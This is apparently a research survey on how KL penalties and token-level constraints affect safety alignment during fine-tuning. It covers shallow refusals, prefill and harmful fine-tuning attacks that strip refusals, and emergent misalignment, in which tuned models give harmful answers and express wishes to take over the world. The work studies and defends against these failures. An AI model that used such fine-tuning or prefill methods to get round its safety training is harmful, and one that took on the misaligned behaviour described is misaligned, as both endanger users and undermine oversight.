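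Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In one example, Llama originally gave two nearly identical refusals to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email after training.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors h across the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the other response:

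CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. On a general preference dataset, pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these falls.

For the refusal data, they used a length-adjusted version of the score and kept only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs, about 18. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The table shows how the average log-probability of the preferred responses changed.

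| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with the imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

After filtering, the models refused more often, even though they were much less likely to write the particular refusals that training favoured. The probability presumably moved to other refusals. Keeping the imitation term made the original wording more likely but preserved the behaviour less well.

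The filter may not suit general training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied it to a general preference dataset and got better results keeping 90% of the pairs than keeping half. It argues for training on difficult pairs in a suitable order instead of discarding them. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often works well, and that displacement is harmless when the probability goes to equally good answers. Such a harmless shift is less likely in mathematics because few answers are correct.

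Changing the divergence behind DPO may also help. Each response contributes to a divergence according to t, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For KL, the function t · log t is lowest at t = 0.37, where the new probability is well below the old one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) argues that functions with a minimum closer to t = 1 make displacement less likely, and proposes ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1.

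### Meaning that belongs to the whole sentence

A token-level similarity measure is useful when only the spelling or vocabulary changes. It can count "no" with a space in front as almost the same answer as "No", where KL would treat the two as unrelated. But many changes of meaning and paraphrases involve more than one token.

A model might normally write "The policy did reduce crime". If it instead writes "not" after "did" and then continues as the reference model would after the same words, the penalty depends mainly on the distance between "not" and "reduce". That distance has nothing to do with how much the sentence's meaning has changed. Conversely, "The policy failed" and "The policy did not work" mean the same thing, but they first differ at "failed" and "did", which are not synonyms.

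One alternative is to compare whole texts. *Sem-DPO* (2026) adds a weight for semantic similarity to DPO when training models to rewrite prompts for image generators, and proves a limit on how far the rewritten prompts can drift from the originals. The usefulness of that limit depends on how well the similarity measure captures meaning. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) compares two sentences that are identical except that one says "happiness" and the other "anger". Their similarity is 0.85 under BERTScore and 0.61 under a model that represents each sentence as a single vector. The second score is more sensitive to the change, but still fairly high for sentences with opposite meanings.

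Judging whether each text entails the other would separate these sentences more reliably. But another model would have to read both texts in full, so a developer could not calculate this kind of penalty from next-token probabilities alone.

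## Refusals decided in the first few tokens

A word's effect on meaning also depends on its position in the response. The first few tokens of a chatbot's answer often determine whether it helps with a request or refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changes a model mainly at these positions.

### Divergence at each position

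Qi and colleagues compared two safety-trained chat models, from the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B families, with their base models, which had learned to predict text but not to refuse. They used another model to produce a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions. They then fed the same answers to each chat model and its base model, and computed the KL divergence of the chat model's next-token distribution from the base model's at each position. The average divergence was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones.

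Neither model wrote these answers, so the sum over positions is not the divergence between whole responses. The measurement shows how the chat model behaves partway through a harmful answer. After the first few tokens, its predictions are close to the base model's, so it tends to continue the answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed 42% of the answers harmfully, rising to 57% when they supplied 40 tokens.

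On its own, the chat model opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To measure the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their answers with them. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
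| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat models gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time without any supplied opening. A refusal opening of about six words therefore made a base model nearly as safe as a chat model. Ordinary text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had already learned this pattern.

The stance of a response several hundred tokens long can thus depend on only a few of them. Changing the stance also takes little divergence, as with the reversed stance discussed earlier. If base Llama gave a harmless answer 31.4% of the time on every prompt, a model that always gave one could diverge from it by as little as ln(1/0.314), or about 1.2 nats, with nearly all of that divergence in the opening tokens.

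### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example responses do not write refusals that begin with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening and so has few chances to learn to recover from one.

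The KL-penalised objective does not require such a shallow change. Suppose that, after a harmful opening, the base model breaks off and refuses 1% of the time, that refusing earns one more point of reward than continuing, and that β is 0.1. The optimal tuned model multiplies the odds of refusing by e¹⁰, so it breaks off 99.6% of the time. Real training falls short of this because it rarely samples such openings.

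Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training has little effect on a token that the model already expects. If the model gives the next token a probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so a token at 99% receives about a hundredth of the maximum push. The later tokens of a refusal are easier to predict than its opening, so they get a smaller push.

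Lyu and colleagues assume that, after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training text a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those later positions is less than C · √(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the model's scores respond to changes in its weights. With a small enough learning rate, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore keep the model's predictions at those positions close to the base model's.

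They checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions. They treat probabilities around 0.5 as high because ordinary prose allows many wordings, but at ε = 0.5 the limit is C, so the theorem no longer implies any reduction. The mechanism is plausible, but the proof does not show how much of the effect the mechanism explains.

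*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) explains this instead by the structure of the loss. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. Neither explanation involves a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

Training on different data can make a model refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model completed it harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Its win rate on a test of general usefulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also diverged more from the base model at later token positions.

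### A tighter constraint on the first five tokens

Refusals that depend on a few tokens are easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The opening tokens again changed most. They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that restrains these tokens more than the rest:

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log [ π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | hₜ) ] )

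The reference model ρ is now the safety-trained chat model, y is a response from the fine-tuning data, and hₜ is the prompt plus the tokens before position t. The log-ratio measures how far training has raised a token's probability above its value under ρ. The logistic function σ levels off as this ratio grows, and a larger βₜ makes it level off sooner. The factor 2/βₜ makes the first update the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

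Differentiating the loss gives the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token, multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / ( 1 + [ π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | hₜ) ]^βₜ )

The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely. The table shows the settings Qi and colleagues used and the weight that remains after training makes a token ten times as likely.

| Position in the response | βₜ | Remaining weight |
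|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 6 and later | 0.1 | 0.89 |

Learning nearly stops at positions 2 to 5 and continues almost normally from position 6. The weight never becomes negative, so the loss slows the rise in a token's probability but, unlike a separate KL term, does not pull that probability back toward the reference.

The next table compares this loss with ordinary fine-tuning for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Task scores measure word overlap for summaries and database queries, and accuracy for mathematics.

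| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On Gemma, the constraint reduced harmful answers after training on the harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9% without lowering mathematics accuracy. It also protected refusals when the training data consisted of summaries or database queries. Ordinary fine-tuning on such data probably teaches a model to start every response in the format of the task, which makes a refusal less likely. These results compare the constraint only with no constraint, so they do not show that an equally strong penalty on every token would have done worse.

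### Penalising changes to refusal words

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison, but they selected tokens by vocabulary instead of position. They had the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions and found the 50 tokens whose average probability increased most relative to its base model. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and the comma.

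Their method adds a forward KL term over these 50 tokens to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with more weight on the tokens that had risen most. The weights apply only to the reference model's side of the divergence, so the term is not at its minimum when the two models agree. Instead, it pulls the tuned model toward the most heavily weighted tokens, which encourages refusal words as well as preserving them.

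The researchers fine-tuned the chat model on 5,000 examples, 90% of them news articles to classify and 10% harmful. They then added the parts of their method one at a time. The last two columns show the rate of harmful answers on two standard tests.

| Training | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.9% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
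| KL over 50 tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| With token weights | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With a corrected reference | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |

Restricting and weighting the penalty helped, but correcting the reference helped most on HarmBench. When a training example is harmful, the reference model is less likely to refuse once part of the harmful answer is in its context, so even matching its predictions perfectly at that point would do little to preserve refusals. Equal weighting was therefore only part of the problem in this experiment. The correction mixes in the predictions that the reference model makes when given the response without the prompt.

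Wang and colleagues also retested Qi and colleagues' loss and got much worse results than the original experiments. After training with this loss on school mathematics with 10% harmful data, Qwen gave harmful answers to 80% of the HarmBench prompts, compared with 29.5% under the new method. Its accuracy was 56%, no better than before training, compared with 81% under the new method. Training made three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of two, or about 7,500 updates. If the loss only slows learning, that many updates could still have removed the refusals, but this would not explain the poor accuracy.

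*Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) also protects a fixed list of safety tokens, but it penalises changes in their raw scores, which the model then converts into probabilities.

### Loosening the penalty on critical tokens

If a few tokens decide the outcome, a penalty on them can also prevent useful learning. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this in a small GPT-2 model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight-digit numbers. The model tended to treat these as shorter numbers, and it made this mistake at a few "critical tokens", where an error always led to a wrong final answer.

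The pre-trained model was less certain at critical tokens than elsewhere, so the researchers weighted the penalty by its certainty:

J(hₜ)ᵇ · log [ π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | hₜ) ], with J = (H_max − H) / H_max

H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and b sets how sharply the penalty falls as uncertainty rises. If J is 0.99 at an ordinary token and 0.86 at a critical one, which is about the measured gap, then b = 10 reduces the penalty to 90% of its usual strength at the ordinary token and 22% at the critical one.

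The model learned eight-digit addition considerably better with this change. Under the ordinary penalty, its probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens often fell back to its starting value. The experiment covers one small model and one task with a rigid format. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting does not help when the reference model is confidently wrong.

Their proposal is the opposite of Qi and colleagues' loss, but the two would often have similar effects in practice. When a chat model refuses a plainly harmful request, it assigns very high probability to its opening words, so weighting by certainty would keep nearly the full penalty on them. A base model's probability is split more evenly between refusing and complying, so the same rule would weaken the penalty and make refusing easier to learn.

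Knowing which tokens a model is uncertain about is not enough to decide which ones should be free to change. For supervised fine-tuning, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) leaves uncertain, fast-changing tokens out of the imitation loss and applies a KL penalty only to them. *Se-DPO* (2026) describes a general form of DPO in which each position has its own penalty strength. Choosing those strengths is difficult because it requires a view of what the model should learn and what it should keep.

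### Safety training that reasons first

Two recent methods have the model consider a request before it answers. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assesses the user's intent, writes a decision such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then replies. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model if the decision is right for the conversation and a reply follows.

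They tested this version on conversations in which a harmful request develops over several turns. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of safe responses across five test sets was 59.9% originally, 66.3% with instructions to use the format, and 90.4% after training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. Both models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, the share refused rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

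Ma and colleagues report that the divergence caused by training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. However, they measured it on the original model's ordinary replies, which contain no assessment or decision. The peak is where the trained model would usually state its decision, so the curve is only indirect evidence about the decision itself.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They gave the models separate rewards for assessing safety in their reasoning, avoiding harmful content, answering consistently with their reasoning, and giving useful answers. They also removed the part of each safety update that would conflict with learning mathematics and programming.

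In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average on general tasks fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. Divergence from the original model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. Some of that divergence may be stylistic, because an initial round of fine-tuning teaches the model a fixed pattern of assessing, refusing and redirecting.

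Both teams used an ordinary KL penalty with the same strength, 0.001, at every position. Equal weighting therefore does not by itself confine the effects of safety training to the first few tokens. The behavior the reward covers and the situations included in training seem to matter more. Because the penalty was so weak, these results don't show whether a strong uniform penalty would also allow such widespread changes.

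### Judgement or habitual phrasing

A model may refuse because it detects that a request is harmful, or because it has a strong tendency to write "I cannot". The base models that continued a supplied refusal did not need to detect harm. A better test of judgement is whether a model begins a refusal for harmful requests but not for harmless ones that sound dangerous. The results above for Qi and colleagues' loss and for the 50-token penalty measure harmful answers and task scores, so they could fail to show that a model had become more likely to refuse overall.

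In another experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the scores of their 50 tokens at every step in Qwen2.5-7B, which multiplied each token's odds relative to the rest of the vocabulary by about 150. Harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. The same boost would apply to any prompt, so it cannot have improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Banning the 50 tokens raised the share of harmful answers to only 41.5%. The model may have refused in other words, which would suggest that its judgement does not depend on particular words. But a model that cannot write "I" or a comma may instead produce text too broken to be harmful.

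Ma and colleagues separated the decision from the reply by overwriting the decision on 104 harmful prompts. When they forced it to "REFUSE", even untrained models always replied safely. When they forced it to "COMPLY", untrained models became much less safe, but trained ones remained far safer. Training had evidently changed how the models wrote the reply as well as which decision they announced. A penalty that protected only the decision word would not protect the change in how they wrote the reply.

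Sun and colleagues found that safe answers and sound reasoning do not always occur together. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on a test that grades both.

| Training | Safe answers | Sound safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.8% | 24.6% |
| GRPO with one reward for safety | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| Separate rewards, including one for reasoning | 98.9% | 77.9% |

With a single reward, the model almost always gave a safe answer but hardly improved at explaining what was wrong with the request. Directly rewarding the reasoning closed much of this gap, although a model's written reasoning does not necessarily determine its answer.

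## Harmful fine-tuning with a penalty toward the original model

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can change much more than whether a model refuses harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

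In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents emergent misalignment. The penalty reduced misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a token-level penalty can preserve a model's values, although it also prevented the model from learning much of what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach.

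### Four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. A customer may upload harmful data, knowingly or not, and the harm may be hard to spot. The company wants to prevent broad misalignment without stopping customers from teaching the model unusual behaviour. A good defence would therefore let the model learn the narrow behaviour in the data, even when that behaviour is bad.

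The four fine-tuning datasets each contain 6,000 harmful examples. The first contains Python code with security flaws and no comments or variable names that hint at them. The other three contain innocent questions about law, medicine and security, with subtly harmful answers written by Claude Sonnet 3.7. An answer was included only if two other language models agreed that it was dangerous.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for one pass over 5,400 examples at a time. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights frozen and trains small matrices added to them. The loss was

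imitation loss + λ · KL(tuned model, original model), with λ = 0.1

Both terms used only the harmful training examples.

To measure emergent misalignment, the researchers asked each tuned model eight open-ended questions in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. GPT-4o-mini also scored answers to 30 held-out questions from each dataset to measure how well the model had learned the narrow harmful behaviour. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for the 7-billion-parameter model.

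| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The original model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions, so the penalty removed most but not all of the change. The penalty also reduced the share of general answers that were incoherent, from between 11% and 23% to at most 2.3%. This matters because incoherent answers do not count as misaligned, so a defence could score well on this test by making answers incoherent.

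The larger model became more misaligned without the penalty. The penalty again reduced misaligned answers, from 40.83% to 5.83% after legal training and from 35.42% to 2.50% after medical training.

### Penalties on internal activations

Kaczér and colleagues also tried LDIFS, which penalizes the squared distance between the model's internal activations and the original model's, measured at every fifth layer. It does not use the output probabilities. At the strength they report (λ = 1), it had almost no effect. After legal training, 26.75% of general answers were misaligned, and after medical training, 20.21% were.

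This is weak evidence against activation penalties in general. The researchers tried strengths from 0.01 to 1, and none made much difference to general misalignment or even to the intended learning in the training field, so the penalties were probably too weak to constrain anything.

A more selective penalty on activations worked well for Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, on one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found the features to penalise in three steps:

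1. They compared the original model with a copy that had become misaligned through bad financial advice, and listed the features that had changed most.
2. They strengthened each feature's change in the original model and reversed it in the misaligned copy, to see whether this caused or cured misaligned answers.
3. They kept the 20 features with the most reliable effects.

During fine-tuning, the penalty applied only when one of these features moved past its level in the original model in the harmful direction. Across six fields, misaligned general answers fell by 93%, while the narrow behaviour that the data taught fell by only about 4%. The method prevented more misalignment than a KL penalty did at similar levels of narrow learning, but it did not work when the penalised features were chosen at random.

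When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass over the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, apparently through other features in the same layer. Adding some of those features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. A KL penalty can't be bypassed this way on the prompts where it applies, because any change in the output probabilities increases it, whichever features cause the change.

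### What the penalty kept the model from learning

The KL penalty made the models learn less from the fine-tuning data. It reduced harmful answers in the training field by between 31% (medical) and 62% (legal) in the 7-billion-parameter model, and by between 41% and 76% in the larger model. A company would welcome this when the data is harmful, but the same penalty would also apply to a customer's harmless data.

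To test harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems in which the symbols have new meanings. If "+" and "×" swap meanings, for example, "4 + 2" equals 8, and "(4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2" equals 8 instead of 10. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Meaning of the symbols | Original model | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
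| Standard | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| "+" and "×" swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| "−" and "÷" swapped as well | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| All four rotated | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |

With the penalty, the model learned none of the new meanings. LDIFS and the other defences tested left scores close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

The problems in this test use familiar digits and symbols in familiar arrangements, and only the meaning of the symbols changes. If the penalty protected only wording, the model should have been free to give "+" a new meaning, but it kept the old one.

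This happens because a change in what "+" means changes which number should follow "4 + 2 =". The original model is given the whole problem and assigns almost all its probability to "6", so the penalty for writing "8" is large. Unlike the fluency score in Lee and colleagues' translation game, a reference model that is given the prompt protects the meaning of a symbol, at least when that meaning determines the next token. But the penalty applies whether the developer wants the change of meaning or fears it.

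The penalty strength alone does not explain why the failure was so complete. Suppose the divergence is the forward KL, averaged over tokens in the same way as the imitation loss. Let d be the distribution of next tokens in the training data. Apart from a constant, the loss at each token is then

−Σ [ d(z) + λ · ρ(z) ] · log π(z), summed over all tokens z

and its minimum is at π = (d + λρ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.1, the ideal model takes 91% of its probabilities from the data and 9% from the original model, so it would usually follow the new rules. The reverse KL gives a similar result. If the original model gives the new answer a probability of 1 in 100,000, the ideal tuned model gives it about 78%.

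The program may have summed the divergence over many tokens instead of averaging it, which the published formula would allow. That would make the penalty much stronger than "0.1" suggests. The results at λ = 1 also suggest a stronger penalty. At that setting, the forward-KL formula would weight the data and the original model equally, yet the model trained on medical data gave harmful medical answers only 0.79% of the time. Setting λ = 0.1 in other code may therefore not give the same penalty strength.

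The penalty did little damage on more ordinary tasks. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Fine-tuning raised the share of answers that were exactly right from zero to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. The answers are phrases copied from the passage, so the original model may already have assigned the right words fairly high probability.

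Kaczér and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty of strength 0.1. At strength 1, accuracy fell to 61.3%, below where it started. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how much a KL penalty would interfere with customers' real tasks.

### Keeping values or learning less

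The penalised models may have stayed aligned because they learned less from the harmful data. A model that fine-tuning barely changes will keep its values, just as it would without any fine-tuning.

This explanation has some mathematical support. Two tuned models could give identical answers to medical questions, half of them harmful, while one is harmless on every other subject and the other is harmful on all of them. A penalty computed on medical examples would be the same for both, so it cannot directly favour the model that is harmful only about medicine. Any tendency toward that model must come from the course of training, for example because the penalty limits how far the shared weights move.

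However, the results for weaker penalties suggest that reduced learning is not the whole explanation. The table compares training without a penalty to training with λ = 0.03.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, λ = 0.03 | Same field, no penalty | Same field, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.54% | 51.60% | 50.23% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 18.38% | 22.73% | 19.57% |
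| Medical | 19.75% | 10.25% | 51.73% | 52.53% |
| Security | 26.25% | 13.79% | 16.83% | 15.13% |

After medical training, general misalignment fell by almost half, while harmful medical answers stayed as common as before. After code training, general misalignment fell by 87% and flawed code by only 3%. The results were less favourable after legal training, where general misalignment fell by 27% and narrow learning by 14%.

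However, the share of harmful answers is a coarse measure of learning, because it can level off while training continues to change the model in other ways. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found evidence of this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where they trained models on insecure code without any penalty. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 with no detectable emergent misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before it appeared.

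Stopping training early can therefore have the same result as a weak penalty, where the model learns the narrow task almost fully but with much less general misalignment. The penalty may work in a similar way, by keeping the model from becoming ever more certain of its harmful answers late in training.

A fair control would compare models that have learned the harmful data equally well. A researcher could train without the penalty, save many checkpoints, and choose the one whose loss on held-out harmful examples matches the penalised model's. If the penalised model still gave fewer misaligned answers to general questions, the penalty would be doing more than slowing training.

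Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide a baseline for such a comparison. In most of their runs, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run with both lower loss and better general alignment than another. The differences were small and shrank as they added test questions. The schedule therefore had little effect on how misaligned a model was at a given loss. If a KL penalty clearly reduced misalignment at the same training loss, that would be good evidence that it protects values.

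The protection may also last only as long as the penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which training with a KL penalty produced a narrowly misaligned model, but a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment general. Soligo and colleagues explain that general misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and requires a smaller change to the weights.

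### How far to trust the numbers

Most of Kaczér and colleagues' results come from single training runs. For legal data at λ = 0.1, they report two sets of figures, one with 2.21% of general answers misaligned and the other with 2.96%. This difference is small compared with the fall from 25.29%, but one of this size could easily change the ranking of two good defences.

The results also depend heavily on the penalty strength, λ. After medical training, the share of harmful medical answers was 52.5% at λ = 0.03, 35.8% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.3. A developer who set λ to 0.3 instead of 0.1 would lose nearly all the learning.

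The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. When Kaczér and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore some of the answers, the scores shifted but the ranking of the methods held. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the measured misalignment of the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

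The code result is based on a particularly small effect. Training on secure code also made 1.34% of answers misaligned, so the flaws in the insecure code added less than three percentage points to that rate. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

When a model is trained on insecure code, switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning can reduce misalignment about as much as adding the KL penalty. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with the same kind and size of LoRA as Kaczér and colleagues, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same data, 0.3% were.

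*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but the effect came largely from differences in response length. When lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned again. These concerns don't undermine the large reductions for legal, medical and security data.

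### Penalising changes on other prompts

A penalty can favour a narrow change directly if it applies to prompts outside the narrow field. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested this in 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and computed the KL penalty only on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation:

imitation loss on medical data + β · KL(tuned model ‖ original model) on the separate examples

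Of the two models compared earlier, the generally harmful one now has the higher penalty because its predictions also change on harmless conversations. The model that is harmful only about medicine has almost no penalty.

Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways of using the separate examples, and none fully avoided the trade-off between narrow learning and general alignment. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of the two, and longer training with the penalty improved the combination further. Simply mixing the examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

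A reader was surprised by the gap between the penalty and mixing, because the two should be nearly equivalent if the mixed-in answers come from the original model. The average imitation loss on text sampled from ρ does equal the forward KL from ρ to π plus a constant, so training on the original model's own answers is a noisy version of a KL penalty. But Azarbal and colleagues took their mixed-in answers from an existing dataset, and some were good only in comparison with a worse alternative. Imitating them could move the model away from its original behaviour, whereas the KL penalty only compared the two models on the same text.

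Kaczér and colleagues had the original model answer harmless prompts from a general dataset, then added these examples to the harmful data. Adding 5% reduced general misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.8% after training on code, 2.5% on legal, 4.5% on medical and 1.6% on security data. Unlike the KL penalty on harmful examples, this did not reduce narrow learning in any of the four fields. It worked less well in the larger model, where 11.4% of general answers were still misaligned after medical training.

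The paper's preferred method selects existing examples that misaligned models predict much less well than the original model does, and leaves out refusals. Adding 5% of these examples reduced general misalignment by about 94% on average, again with narrow learning intact. The KL penalty's large downside in the main experiment therefore seems to come from applying it to the harmful examples themselves, where it directly opposes the training goal.

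The choice of other prompts matters too. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model improved at mathematics but became more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine.

The researchers then used examples in which the assistant corrects a mistaken user about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples and a penalty on activations both gave promising results, but gradient projection worked best. It removes the part of each training update that would change the model along the direction given by these separate examples. The differences between methods are uncertain because they varied considerably across six training runs. Only examples about greatest common divisors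 prevented false confirmations on that subject. A penalty on one set of prompts may therefore protect poorly against changes on prompts close to the training task.

A similar task may matter more than a similar subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built harmful datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread easily between subjects within the same task but less easily between tasks, except for advice and tutoring, which had strong transfer between them. So if a customer's data consists of medical advice, it would be sensible to apply a penalty to advice on other subjects, and less useful to apply one to summaries of medical articles.

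Repairing a misaligned model seems to depend less on which examples are used. Askin and colleagues found that further training on aligned data from almost any combination of subject and task reduced misalignment to near zero. But they trained the model to imitate good answers after it had become misaligned, and a penalty applied during harmful training may need examples with closer coverage.

Another option is to constrain tokens that appear in every conversation. A June 2026 paper on the "Piggyback Hypothesis" applies regularisation to the tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. These markers may matter, because in the original work on emergent misalignment, models gave far more misaligned answers when the template presented them as an assistant than as a second user. Since the markers are the same whatever the subject, a constraint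 on them could cover prompts that a set of 300 conversations would miss. It would also apply during the harmful training conversations, so it could interfere with learning there.

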